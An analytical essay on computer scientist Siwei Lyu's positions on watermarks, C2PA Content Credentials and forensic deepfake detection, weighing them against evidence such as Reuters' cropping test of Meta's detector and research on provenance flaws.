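# Siwei Lyu on watermarks, content provenance and deepfake detection

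## Who Siwei Lyu is and how the three technical defenses differ

Siwei Lyu is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), who works on telling genuine photographs, video and audio from fakes. The field goes by the name of media forensics. Since 2018 much of Lyu's work in it has concerned deepfakes, meaning images, audio, video or text that somebody makes or alters with generative AI in order to mislead, often by imitating a real person. "Synthetic media" is the wider term, for anything that generative AI makes or alters, harmless material included. (Lyu himself is loose about this. In *Wrestling with the deepfakes* (2024), Lyu applied "deepfake" to synthetic media in general; in *DeepFake the menace* (2024), Lyu kept it for media that people create to mislead. The two came out eight days apart.)

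Lyu builds detectors but says that they are not enough. He thinks watermarks, signed records of where a file came from, and public education are also needed. He has discussed watermarks and signed records only briefly, in some passages in articles, a few slides, and answers to reporters, so testing his position requires other people's technical evidence.

### Lyu's work

Lyu entered the field through a lecture he heard in 2001, as a new graduate student at Dartmouth College. There, Hany Farid, a pioneer of media forensics, described a problem that needed a classification algorithm, and Lyu offered a newer one he was studying. Lyu told Futurum in *Detecting deepfakes* (2024) that the algorithm worked, and Farid later supervised his thesis. Lyu's faculty page, University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu*, lists his doctorate in 2005, his time at the University at Albany from 2008 to 2020, and more than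 270 refereed papers.

In 2018 he developed what he calls the world's first dedicated method for detecting deepfake videos. It exploited an artifact, a flaw that the generating process leaves behind. Missing blinks are a simple example. Synthetic faces often did not blink because developers trained their models on face photos from the internet, and almost everyone in those photos had their eyes open.

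Lyu has directed the University at Buffalo's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science since 1 January 2026, as the university announced in *Siwei Lyu named director of Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science* (2026). He also founded and directs the UB Media Forensic Lab, and is founding co-director of the university's Center for Information Integrity.

The laboratory's public tool is the DeepFake-o-meter, a free, open-source website that runs several detectors on a file the user uploads. Research groups around the world wrote the detectors, and Lyu's team put them behind one interface. In spring 2026, Lyu described it as the only free and open-source service of its kind for ordinary users. People had used it more than 27,000 times by January 2026. Its users include fact-checkers. The University at Buffalo's list of press mentions includes PolitiFact, which used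 the tool in debunking an audio clip about Bill and Hillary Clinton, and Snopes, which tried it on a video of the actor Macaulay Culkin.

### One photo, three tests

Suppose a photo appears online of a politician hugging a businessman who is under indictment, and the politician's office calls it a fake. Newsrooms ask Lyu about images like this. *Journalists turn to AI expert Lyu to spot deepfakes* (Dinki, 2023) describes a request from the news agency AFP about viral images of Joe Biden and Kamala Harris embracing in the White House, supposedly to celebrate Donald Trump's indictment. For the politician's photo, a newsroom can try a watermark detector, a provenance check and a forensic detector, each of which tests for something different.

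A watermark is a visible or invisible signal in the content itself that software or a viewer can later recognize. A company that runs an image generator can have it adjust pixel values to form a pattern too faint for anyone to see, then offer a detector that searches for the pattern. If the detector finds it in the hug photo, the company's generator very probably made or edited the picture. If the detector finds nothing, a camera may have taken the photo, or it may have come from a generator that leaves no mark or from another company's generator, whose mark this detector cannot read. Editing may also have destroyed the mark. In July 2026, Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after cropping, as the University at Buffalo noted in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (2026).

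So a photo with no detected mark may still be synthetic. In an invented example, a newsroom receives 100 doubtful photos, of which 50 are synthetic, and 30 of those 50 still carry a mark that the detector can read. The detector flags those 30, leaving 70 photos, of which 20, or 29%, are synthetic. That is lower than the original 50%, but still too high for a careful editor to print one of the remaining photos on the strength of this check.

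Let *p* be the share of synthetic photos in the pile and *m* the share of synthetic photos that carry a readable mark. If the detector never reports a mark on a genuine photo, the chance that an unmarked photo is synthetic is *p*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *pm*). If the pile contains any synthetic photos, this chance is zero only when *m* is 1, meaning that every generator leaves a mark and every mark survives. Someone who means to deceive can pick a generator that leaves no mark, so *m* is likely to be lowest for the photos that a newsroom worries about most.

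How a website words the result matters too. Ziv (2026) argued in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, an opinion piece in Time, that such tools may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in anything labeled genuine. A website checking the hug photo could accurately report "no mark found", but showing a green tick would be inaccurate.

People can also put watermarks on real photos. Lyu described digital watermarking this way in 2024, as invisible signals added to authentic media so that someone can verify it later. Under such a scheme, a watermark on the hug photo would be evidence that it is genuine. A missing watermark would still prove nothing, since most cameras do not add one.

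Provenance is a record of where a media file came from, what made it and how it was edited. A provenance check tests whether a trusted party signed that record. Roughly, the camera or editing program computes a hash, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters the file. It bundles the hash with statements about the file, such as the device and the edits, and signs the bundle with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the bundle and whether anything has changed since.

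The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open technical standard for these records, and records that follow it are called Content Credentials. *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI*, a workshop report from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, presents the standard as groundwork for compatible provenance tools worldwide.

A valid signature from a news agency's camera is strong evidence that the hug photo is authentic, provided one trusts the agency and its control of the key. A valid record can also be evidence that an image is synthetic, because a generator may sign a statement that it made the image. The newsroom learns almost nothing from a missing record, because most photos never had one and a screenshot of a signed photo does not keep the signature. If a signature fails to match, somebody changed the file or its record after the signing,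 possibly to deceive or just to resize the picture.

Lyu has also written about a related approach called controlled capture, in which software extracts distinctive statistical features from a genuine recording and stores them securely, possibly on a blockchain (a ledger that is copied across many computers and very hard to alter). Later copies of the recording can then be compared with the stored features.

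Forensic detection judges whether content is synthetic from the content alone, without a watermark or provenance record. In Lyu's classification, some detectors look for physical or bodily errors, such as reflections that point in different directions in a person's two eyes. Others look for anomalies that the generating software introduces into the signal. The most common detectors are neural networks that learn their own cues from large collections of real and fake examples.

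Many of these detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cutoff above which a photo counts as synthetic. Lowering the cutoff catches more fakes but also produces more false positives, which are genuine items wrongly reported as AI-generated. A "not synthetic" result for the hug photo means that the detector did not find enough of the traces it can recognize. This is some evidence that the photo is not AI-generated, because it comes from examining the picture and not from the absence of a label. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the detector misses fakes from the generator in question, which a newsroom can't look up if it doesn't know which generator to suspect.

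All three checks can fail to detect the same fake if the generator leaves no watermark, the file has no Content Credentials, and the synthesis method is newer than the examples used to train the forensic detector.

### The 2019 testimony

Lyu's proposals in 2019 centered on forensic detection. On 26 September, while still at Albany, he testified before the Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee of the House science committee. The other witnesses were Farid, by then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Camille François of Graphika, a company that analyzes online networks.

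The session began with a fake video of Representative Michael Waltz, a former Green Beret, cheering for Navy's football team against Army's. The face was Waltz's, but the expressions and voice were Representative Don Beyer's. In the transcript, House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Online Imposters and Disinformation* (2020), Lyu explained that his team had made the video from a one-minute YouTube clip of Waltz, using a computer that cost about $3,000 and some eight hours of mostly automatic processing. Waltz's office had consented but supplied no footage, and finding the clip took half an hour.

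In his written testimony in *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, Lyu (2019) made two technical recommendations: improve forensics, and make it harder to train deepfake software on videos from the internet. Under forensics, he described detectors that look for traces of the warping that fits a synthetic face onto a moving head, detectors that check for blinking and heartbeat, and neural networks that learn to spot the output of other neural networks. He acknowledged that the best of them had done well on benchmark datasets but that nobody had yet tested them on real-life deepfakes.

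In the same passage, Lyu wrote that no single technology or method would be a "silver bullet" and that an effective solution might combine "all these approaches." The approaches he had just listed were kinds of forensic detector, so he was probably not yet calling for detection to be combined with watermarks and provenance.

His second recommendation was what he called "adversarial noise," changes to a picture's pixels that a human viewer cannot see but that cause face-detection software to fail. The face-swapping software of the time first found the target's face in each frame and located landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It then warped the face to a standard size and position, had a neural network synthesize a new face, and warped the result back into the frame. Adversarial noise might stop the software at the first step, which would keep it from collecting training faces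 automatically. People would have to add the noise before they uploaded a picture.

Lyu conceded that a dedicated adversary could get around the noise by marking the face by hand in every frame, which he calculated would take 1,500 selections for each minute of video at 25 frames a second. That would deter a casual prankster, but it is less of an obstacle to someone with a serious motive, since at two seconds a frame the work takes under an hour. The noise also doesn't protect footage that is already online without it, like the clip of Waltz.

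Watermarks and provenance standards do not appear in the written testimony. Provenance standards are absent partly because C2PA did not exist until 2021. Watermarking was already a known idea, and Farid raised it at the hearing. When the chairwoman asked what safeguards researchers could adopt, he proposed that those who release synthesis code build a distinct watermark into its output. He added that such a mark could be attacked but would serve as a first line of defense.

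Farid also distinguished proactive techniques, such as signing a recording as it is captured, from reactive ones, which search for signs of manipulation afterward. Proactive techniques, he said, "tell us what is real, not what is fake." They could handle billions of uploads a day but required special camera software and the platforms' cooperation. Reactive techniques required neither, but no universal one could work at that scale.

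Lyu spoke about watermarks once, when Beyer asked him how watermarking compared with blockchain and controlled capture, and whether one was better or both were necessary. Lyu called the technologies "somehow complementary." He told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that a watermark is embedded in the image, while a blockchain offers a way to check that the watermark is consistent with the original. He said the two could work together, and that watermarks could also work on their own. His brief answer concerned marks that help to authenticate genuine media, whereas Farid proposed marking synthetic output. It shows that Lyu regarded these tools as compatible in 2019, though he had not come to recommend them.

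Beyer then asked whether the contest between people who make fakes and people who detect them could ever end. Lyu said he was pessimistic because the makers of fakes would keep improving their algorithms to beat each new detector. In his written testimony he had gone further and said attackers had the advantage, since they can adjust their software whenever somebody publishes a detection method. He concluded at the time that the government should spend more on detection and protection, particularly through the National Science Foundation. He also wanted the foundation to review research that could be misused and to control the release of the resulting code.

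Lyu discussed public education only briefly. Asked what to tell a 13- or 14-year-old, he suggested showing children fake videos so that they know such videos exist. He said that one child had seen so many from him that she now distrusted any video he showed her. He offered this as evidence that the method works, though a habit of doubting everything would be a problem for anyone trying to prove that a photo is genuine.

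Lyu returned to these subjects in the following places:

- **November 2023:** Lyu's *Combatting with DeepFakes* (2023), slides for NIST's *The Third International Workshop on Open Media Forensics Challenge* (2023)
- **3 June 2024:** Lyu's article *Wrestling with the deepfakes*, which Open Access Government ran with the label "Commercial Profile"
- **11 June 2024:** Lyu's position paper *DeepFake the menace*, in *Organizational Cybersecurity Journal*
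- **2 October 2025:** remarks to NBC News, in University at Buffalo's *OpenAI's Sora 2 thrills and alarms the internet* (2025)
- **26 December 2025:** an article by Lyu, The Conversation's *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (2025)
- **10 July 2026:** remarks to Reuters, which the University at Buffalo excerpted

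## Watermarks: what Lyu says they can do and where they fail

Lyu told Reuters in July 2026 that watermarks can work very well while intact, but that cropping, resizing, heavy compression or editing may weaken them. That one sentence is his fullest comment on how watermarks fail. How much a watermark can be weakened and still be detected depends on how the detector decides whether one is present.

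### How a detector reads an invisible mark

Suppose the company behind an image generator picks a secret string of 32 bits (zeros and ones). When the generator makes a picture, a program called an encoder slightly changes many pixel values to embed the string. It spreads each bit over a wide area so a small edit can't erase it. After the picture is shared, a messaging app compresses it, somebody takes a screenshot, and somebody else crops out the background.

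When a newsroom uploads what is left of the picture, a decoder reads out 32 bits. It does this for any picture, even one that was never watermarked, in which case the bits are random. Getting a string back therefore doesn't show that the picture was watermarked. The detector has to count how many of the 32 bits match the company's string and compare the count with a threshold, which is 26 in this invented example.

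If each bit matches with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that an image passes is

P(pass) = Σ C(32, *k*) *q*ᵏ (1 − *q*)³²⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 26, 27, …, 32

where C(32, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 32. For an unmarked image *q* is 0.5, which makes all 4,294,967,296 possible strings equally likely. Only 1,149,017 of them agree with the company's string in 26 or more places, so chance alone passes about 0.027% of unmarked images.

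For a marked image, *q* depends on the damage. If each bit survives with probability 0.95, the image passes about 99.9% of the time. At 0.70, it passes only about 11% of the time, even though the decoder still reads most of the bits correctly.

The company could lower the threshold to rescue damaged images, but it would then flag more unmarked ones:

| Matches needed | Unmarked images that pass | Marked images that pass, *q* = 0.95 | Marked images that pass, *q* = 0.70 |
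|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.027% | 99.9% | 11% |
| 24 | 0.35% | over 99.9% | 34% |
| 22 | 2.5% | over 99.9% | 64% |

A false-positive rate of 2.5% would be far too high for a popular tool. Google's watermark is called SynthID. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, anyone can upload an image, video or audio clip to the Gemini chatbot to check whether Google's AI made or altered it. PPC Land, an online advertising trade site, reports that people had run 50 million such checks by 19 May 2026. If the invented detector ran that many checks on unmarked images, it would wrongly flag about 1.25 million with a threshold of 22 and about 13,000 with a threshold of 26.

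A longer string helps a lot. With 128 bits and a threshold of 84, the false-positive rate stays near 0.03%, but roughly 88% of marked images pass when *q* is 0.70. The catch is that the encoder has to fit four times as many bits into the same pixels, which makes each bit fainter or the whole mark easier to see. (Real bits aren't independent, either. A crop can throw off the decoder's alignment with the pattern and ruin many of them at once.)

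### The Reuters test

Meta previewed its detection tool in July 2026, when it launched an image generator called Muse Image. Every Muse Image picture carries an invisible watermark, Content Seal, and Meta said on its website that the tool could identify the company's own pictures even after cropping. Reuters generated 40 images, and the tool recognized all of them. Reuters then cropped the same images to between about a third and a half of their original size, and the tool missed 22 of the 40 (55%).

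The sample was only forty images, so even if they were typical, the true miss rate for crops like these could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Reuters reported no results for unmarked photos, so the test gives no estimate of false positives. The crops also removed much of each image, although an editor who cuts one face out of a group photo removes at least as much.

Meta replied that the tool was a preview. It said it had designed the mark to survive common edits but that heavy cropping might destroy the signal, a more modest claim than the one on its website.

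The hypothetical 32-bit detector illustrates how a watermark could fail this abruptly. Its pass rate falls to 45%, the rate in the Reuters test, when 78% to 79% of the bits survive. Meta's string and threshold may be quite different, but any detector with a cutoff can go from almost always finding the watermark to missing it more than half the time while most of the signal is still in the picture.

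Lyu told Reuters that he had not evaluated Meta's tool, and the University at Buffalo repeats this in its notice of the story. His remark was about watermarks in general, and it ended with a qualification: the loss depends "on how the watermark is designed." So he did not say that cropping defeats watermarks. Reuters supplied the evidence that cropping often defeated this one, and could do so because Meta had let outsiders use the detector. (Lyu had complained in 2025 that OpenAI's invisible mark for its video app Sora could only be tested internally, as the University at Buffalo recorded.)

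Other marks have held up better. In July 2026, a hoax image of Senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms, partly as screenshots, but its SynthID mark survived and exposed the fake, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) warned in a guide to the companies' checkers, however, that heavy compression, filters or edits could still defeat SynthID. It had seen the detector miss a Google-made image that had been photographed on a screen.

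Sarah Barrington, a doctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, defended watermarks to Reuters, saying that catching even 90% of cases would be a great leap from zero. She has a point. In the earlier pile of 100 doubtful photos, half of them synthetic, a readable mark on 90% of the synthetic ones would cut the chance that an unmarked photo is synthetic to about 9%. If only 45% had a readable mark, as with the Reuters crops, the chance would be about 35%. But Barrington's 90% was hypothetical, and people trying to deceive would lower the real share by avoiding or removing marks.

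### Marking genuine media and marking AI output

In his 2024 position paper, Lyu discusses watermarking authentic media so that it can be verified later and, separately, having generators watermark what they make. He doesn't compare the two uses.

He also describes a cross between the two, in which people add invisible "traces" to photos that somebody might use as training data. Software can then extract the traces from deepfakes made by a model trained on those photos. Lyu calls the traces "reliable and definite evidence." That seems too strong, since enough treated photos have to end up in the training set, and millions of untreated ones are already online. His paper also mentions face-animation tools that need just one image of the target. Giving a treated photo to a model that has already been trained is a different problem from the one he describes.

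An attacker's goal depends on what the watermark is used for. Suppose cameras marked genuine photos. If someone stripped the mark from the photo of the politician hugging the indicted businessman, the photo would become as doubtful as any ordinary one. That would be a loss, but the newsroom would be no worse off than it is today. The serious threat would be a forger who copied the camera's mark onto a fake, because the newsroom would then have a reason to print the fake.

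If generators watermark their output, a deceiver will want to remove the mark from a fake so that it looks like any other unmarked picture. A deceiver can also forge a mark to discredit a real picture. If the hug photo were real, the politician's staff could put a generator's mark on a copy, circulate it, and invite reporters to check it for a watermark.

In 2024 Lyu described how attackers can mislead forensic detectors, but he did not mention removal or forgery when he discussed watermarks. His 2026 comment covers "any modification" that damages the signal, which would include a deliberate attack, but his examples were ordinary edits. Other researchers supplied the evidence on attacks.

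### Removal and forgery

In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo presented a tool that removes watermarks without any information about how they work, or even whether an image has one. It succeeded more than half the time on images from different AI models, including images marked with SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature, according to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*. The altered images looked unchanged to the naked eye.

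That title overstates the result. A method that works a little more than half the time leaves many watermarks in place, and these still help catch people, particularly those who never thought to remove them. But a determined attacker who wants one convincing fake of a politician can make 20 versions and needs only one to lose its watermark.

The evidence on forgery is older. In 2023 Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland and his coauthors removed every kind of image watermark they tested. They also added watermarks to pictures that people had made, which caused false positives. TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them* quotes Feizi saying that no reliable watermarking existed "at this point." Companies have had three years to improve their watermarks since then, so his verdict doesn't settle how well today's would do. The 0.027% in the 32-bit example covers only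 accidental matches, not cases where somebody deliberately puts the right string into a genuine photo.

A decoder that reads the same file twice should get the same bits, so when a detector changes its answer about a file, the fault is probably in the software around the decoder rather than in the watermark. A reporter on deadline can't tell which is at fault. In *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, Schenk (2026) described how the fact-checking site Lead Stories got contradictory SynthID results from Gemini for the same video. In further tests, the chatbot appeared to keep reporting the result for the first file in a conversation after the user had moved on to another. In *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide if Its Own AI Made Doctored Photo*, The Intercept (2026) had reported a similar reversal in January over a picture the White House posted that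 showed the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest.

The developers claim less for their watermarks than critics sometimes suggest. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that it had not built SynthID to directly stop motivated adversaries such as hackers, though the mark could make it harder to use AI content maliciously. In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI says it added SynthID to its images because a watermark can survive a screenshot, which metadata (information stored alongside the picture) often does not. If OpenAI's public checker finds neither a watermark nor metadata, it rightly gives no definite answer about whether OpenAI's tools made the image.

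*Generative Propaganda* (2025) argues that watermarks are useful even when people remove them, because removing one can indicate an intent to deceive, which is useful in court. This works best with visible marks, since removing one may leave a smudge in the corner. If an invisible mark is gone, a court would first need evidence that it had existed, such as the original file or the generator company's records. The court would also have to rule out innocent cropping, which a defendant could easily claim after the Reuters test.

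### Lyu's idea for processors

None of this helps with generators that never add a watermark. Anyone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer can delete the code that adds the watermark. Some developers build the watermark into the model itself, but researchers have shown that further training can remove it.

Lyu raised a possible answer in the 2024 position paper. If regulators required all GPUs and CPUs (a computer's graphics and central processors) to block generative models that don't watermark their output, manufacturers would have to build their future chips that way. Older models without watermarks would stop working, he reasoned, and all AI-generated content would be identifiable, so society would not depend entirely on deepfake detectors.

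Lyu gives the idea three sentences, puts it as a hypothetical, and doesn't say how a chip would enforce the rule. It seems fairer to treat it as a suggestion than as a worked-out policy. It does address the right gap, since a rule for chips might cover people at home, whom a rule for companies misses.

But the conclusion doesn't follow even if every manufacturer obeys, because Lyu's rule applies to processors they have yet to build. An unmarked model from 2024 would not run on the new chips, but it would still run on the many graphics cards from 2024. Owners of those cards could also refuse any update that added the restriction. Since existing models make pictures good enough to fool people, someone who wanted to deceive would have little need for a new chip.

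It is also hard to see how the chip could identify what it was running. A processor runs an image generator as a long series of multiplications and additions, much as it runs a video game or a weather forecast. Manufacturers could build chips that run only programs approved by some authority, roughly as game consoles do, but extending that to every general-purpose computer would give the authority control over nearly all software, which is a great deal of power to grant for the sake of labeling pictures.

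Even if every chip in the world complied and every generated picture started out with a watermark, somebody could still remove the mark by cropping the picture, photographing it on a screen or using a removal tool. The picture would be "identifiable" when it left the generator, but perhaps not by the time a copy reached a newsroom.

In his paper, Lyu treats regulation as a way of raising the cost of making deepfakes, which a measure can do even if some people evade it. The processor rule still looks poor by this more lenient standard, because everyone who buys a computer would bear its costs, while a deceiver could get around it by buying a secondhand graphics card.

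Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form. A code of practice that the European Commission finalized on 20 July 2026 calls for at least two layers of marking, PPC Land reports. A rule for these companies is far easier to enforce than a rule for chips, though it does little about someone running an altered model at home. OpenAI already uses two layers on its images, a SynthID watermark in the pixels and a signed C2PA record attached to the file. The record can carry much more information than the watermark.

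## Signed provenance and Content Credentials in Lyu's account

Suppose the photo of the politician hugging the indicted businessman is genuine, and a news agency photographer took it with a camera that adds Content Credentials. (The first consumer camera to do so was Leica's M11-P in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).) Whether the credential helps anyone depends on what happens to the file between the camera and the reader.

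### From the camera to an upload

When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera writes statements about the file, called assertions. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds, two of which are compulsory. One records the actions behind the file, so far only its creation by the camera. The other contains a hash of the image data, which ties the record to this picture. The camera can add the time, the place and its own model. It then gathers the assertions into a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key.

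A signature is only useful if people know whose key made it. The C2PA standard identifies key holders with certificates, the same technology browsers use to check websites. A certificate authority confirms who holds a key, and C2PA publishes a list of the authorities it trusts.

Back at the agency, a picture editor crops the photo and brightens it. The camera's hash no longer matches, so the editing program makes a new record. It checks the camera's record, notes the result, and keeps that record inside the new one as an "ingredient." It then lists the crop and the brightening as actions, computes a hash of the edited picture, and signs everything with its own key. Anyone who opens the edited file can read about both stages. They can't recompute the camera's hash, though, because the original pixels are gone, so they have to trust that the editing program checked it properly.

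Besides checking the signature and recomputing the hash, a viewer's software traces the certificate back to an authority on the trust list.

Then the agency posts the photo on social media. The platform shrinks and compresses it, producing a new file without the record. Copying the old record across would not have been enough, because, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out, re-encoding an image breaks the hash even when the picture looks the same. Like the editing program, the platform would have to sign a new record, this one listing the resizing.

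From January 2027, California law will require large platforms to detect standard provenance data, show it to users, and keep it where technically feasible, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026).

A newsroom that receives the social-media copy has no record to check. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, advises against automatically distrusting such a file, since people may withhold provenance for privacy or lack the equipment to add it. The agencies also expect that the public may come to suspect unsigned media once credentials are common. That suspicion would help the politician's office dismiss the only picture of the hug if it came from a bystander whose old phone couldn't add credentials.

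### Finding a lost record

C2PA's remedy is to store a second copy of the record online and use the picture itself to find it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes the procedure. Before signing, the software hides a watermark in the pixels, containing a short identifier and a pointer to the online copy. It also computes a fingerprint, a code based on the picture's general appearance, which barely changes when the picture is resized. It adds both to the record.

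When the stripped copy reaches the newsroom, a program reads the identifier from the watermark, fetches the stored record and verifies its signature. It also compares the copy's fingerprint with the one in the record, which should reveal if a forger has moved the agency's watermark onto a different picture.

A fingerprint match may not expose a forgery made by altering one detail of the agency's own photo, such as the name on a badge, because a fingerprint has to tolerate small changes to be useful. The exact hash doesn't help, since it fails for every resized copy, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. The newsroom learns only that its copy looks very much like a photo the agency signed. To rule out a small alteration, it should ask the agency for the original, since C2PA's scheme needs to store only the record, not the picture.

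If the watermark is gone as well, the program can search the stored records by fingerprint alone. Suppose that fingerprints are 64 bits long and that two of them match if they differ in at most 10 places. If unrelated pictures have random fingerprints, the chance that two of them match is

P(match) = Σ C(64, *k*) / 2⁶⁴, summed over *k* = 0, 1, …, 10

or about one in 100 million. That sounds negligible, but a search through a billion records would turn up about ten wrong matches. Real photos would probably do worse, because so many of them look alike (politicians at podiums, for instance). C2PA recommends showing fingerprint results to a person for review.

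Young and colleagues at Microsoft reached a similar view after comparing the techniques separately and together. They favor a signed record with a watermark that leads back to it, and would keep fingerprints for manual investigations. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has a stake in its success, but its researchers expect the most advanced attackers, such as nation states, to be able to defeat all three techniques.

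### What a valid record proves

If the newsroom obtains the agency's original file and every check succeeds, it knows whose key signed the record and that the protected data hasn't changed since, but not whether the politician actually hugged the businessman. The photographer could have hired two lookalikes or pointed the camera at a synthetic picture on a good screen, and the camera would have signed either image. C2PA states explicitly that its credentials include no judgment about whether the recorded information is true. The newsroom still has to decide whether it trusts the agency, though that is usually easier than judging whether some pixels look right.

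An accurate record can also help somebody discredit a genuine photo. OpenAI says its public checker looks for signals that its tools "processed" a file. If the politician's staff had ChatGPT retouch one corner of the real photo, the new file could carry a valid record that an AI tool was involved, and the staff could present this as proof of a fake. Young and colleagues call such tricks "reversal" attacks. They suggest that checking tools should show where a picture was edited, which would help here if reporters looked at that information.

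Checking signatures can go wrong too. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that Adobe's checker still reported the signature as valid. A second checker reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The C2PA standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional for privacy reasons, since asking an online service about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at.

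Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced the timestamp on a signed image without any checker detecting the change, because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. In the case of the hug photo, this could let a real hug from years before the indictment pass for one from last week. They also changed the apparent location of a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, because that phone leaves GPS data outside the protected part of the file. The standard allows this so that people can remove their location later.

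Another of their examples came from a pilot program run by Arizona's secretary of state. An image that passed validation in January 2025 failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. That problem, at least, looks avoidable, because C2PA lets a signer add a trusted timestamp before the certificate expires, which keeps the record valid for longer.

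The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. That seems right if relying on it means treating a green tick as conclusive. But a newsroom that receives a signed original from an agency it knows, and then phones the agency, is still better off than one with no record. Version 2.3 of the standard, in January 2026, adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but they say that version 2.4, in April, addressed none of their concerns.

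### Lyu on provenance

Lyu appears never to have published a detailed critique of C2PA, and he has not publicly addressed these problems with certificates and timestamps. He clearly supports provenance but has said very little about it. In his 2023 slides, he listed "content authentication and provenance" first among the defenses under the heading that "we need all" of them, but the slide gives no further detail.

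The 2024 position paper gives C2PA one sentence. It comes in a passage about authenticating real media, where Lyu writes that C2PA and the Content Authenticity Initiative have supported this work and that Adobe initiated both. (That is only half right about C2PA, which brought together Adobe's initiative and Project Origin, led by Microsoft and the BBC.)

The same passage covers controlled capture, which stores a genuine recording's statistical features for later comparison. Lyu doesn't compare this approach with C2PA, but it has one clear advantage over a record attached to the file, because a platform can't strip features stored elsewhere. If the agency had registered the hug photo, the newsroom might be able to match even a compressed copy.

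Controlled capture resembles C2PA's fingerprints in this respect, and its matching would have to be similarly tolerant. The method also depends heavily on who may register a recording. A forger who registered a fake would later get a match for it, and a blockchain would preserve the false entry like any other.

Lyu gave provenance a larger role in a December 2025 article for The Conversation. He argued that synthetic media could now reliably fool ordinary people in many everyday settings, such as low-resolution video calls, and that a few seconds of audio was enough to clone a voice. He concluded that defense would shift from human judgment to "infrastructure-level protections." He named cryptographically signed media, AI tools that use the C2PA specifications, and forensic tools such as his laboratory's DeepFake-o-meter.

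Including AI tools was a change from the 2024 paper, which mentioned C2PA only in connection with real media. In the rest of the article, Lyu forecasts where defense will have to come from. He doesn't assess how well signed media has worked so far, or discuss what happens when a platform removes the record. The shift away from human judgment also can't be complete, because somebody still has to decide which signers to trust.

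This part of the article's remedy also doesn't quite match its main worry. Lyu expected deepfakes to move toward real-time synthesis, with scammers using avatars that respond to their victims on video calls. A person on such a call is watching a live stream and has no finished file to check. C2PA had a task force on live video and audio by September 2025, so the standard may come to cover calls, but a victim could infer very little from an unsigned call until most honest callers signed theirs. Lyu doesn't explain how provenance would help in this case.

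### Sora 2

Lyu's most specific comments on a company's provenance measures concern Sora 2, the video generator that OpenAI released on 30 September 2025 together with a social app. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that every video would carry C2PA metadata and, at launch, a visible watermark. It also had internal search tools that it said could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy."

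In NBC News' *Pikachu at war and Mario on the street*, published within days of the launch, Lyu said that OpenAI's visible and invisible watermarks and its tracing tools complemented the metadata and added a layer of protection. But he wanted more testing. He said that only OpenAI could test the invisible watermark and the tracing tools, "so it is hard to judge how well they work at this point."

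The complaint about the tracing tools was fair. The invisible watermark is harder to explain, because neither the launch announcement nor OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists one. The announcement refers to "invisible provenance signals," but the only such signal it describes is the C2PA metadata, which anyone with a C2PA reader can inspect. In May 2026, OpenAI described its past work on watermarks and mentioned only visible ones for Sora. Lyu may have had other information, or he may have read the announcement as promising more than it did.

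University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu Quoted in NBC News on Media Integrity* quotes a sentence about Sora that calls "multiple layers of authentication" key to proving where AI-generated content comes from. The wording is probably not Lyu's. In the NBC story, the reporter uses the phrase and writes that Lyu "agreed" with the idea, so it is reasonable to credit him with the view.

Outsiders could at least test the visible mark. For 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, reporters tried three websites that offered to remove it, and all three did so seamlessly within seconds. NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora* also found the mark easy to remove. NewsGuard had asked Sora for videos based on 20 false claims and got 16, mostly in the form of news broadcasts. Without the mark, such videos could pass for clips from real news programs.

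Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* reported in October 2025 that the higher-quality Sora 2 Pro videos, which customers could make through OpenAI's API, had no visible watermark. Those customers therefore didn't need a tool to remove one.

The metadata may have been missing from many videos from the start. In *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a LessWrong user reported finding no C2PA data in visibly marked downloads, but did find it in the unmarked downloads available to subscribers on the $200-a-month Pro plan. This was one person's test, so it can't establish how OpenAI treated all its videos. If the pattern was general, each downloaded video had one public signal instead of the two OpenAI had promised. A watermark-removal website would then remove the only signal from an ordinary user's video, and uploading a Pro user's video to a site that strips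 metadata would remove its only signal too.

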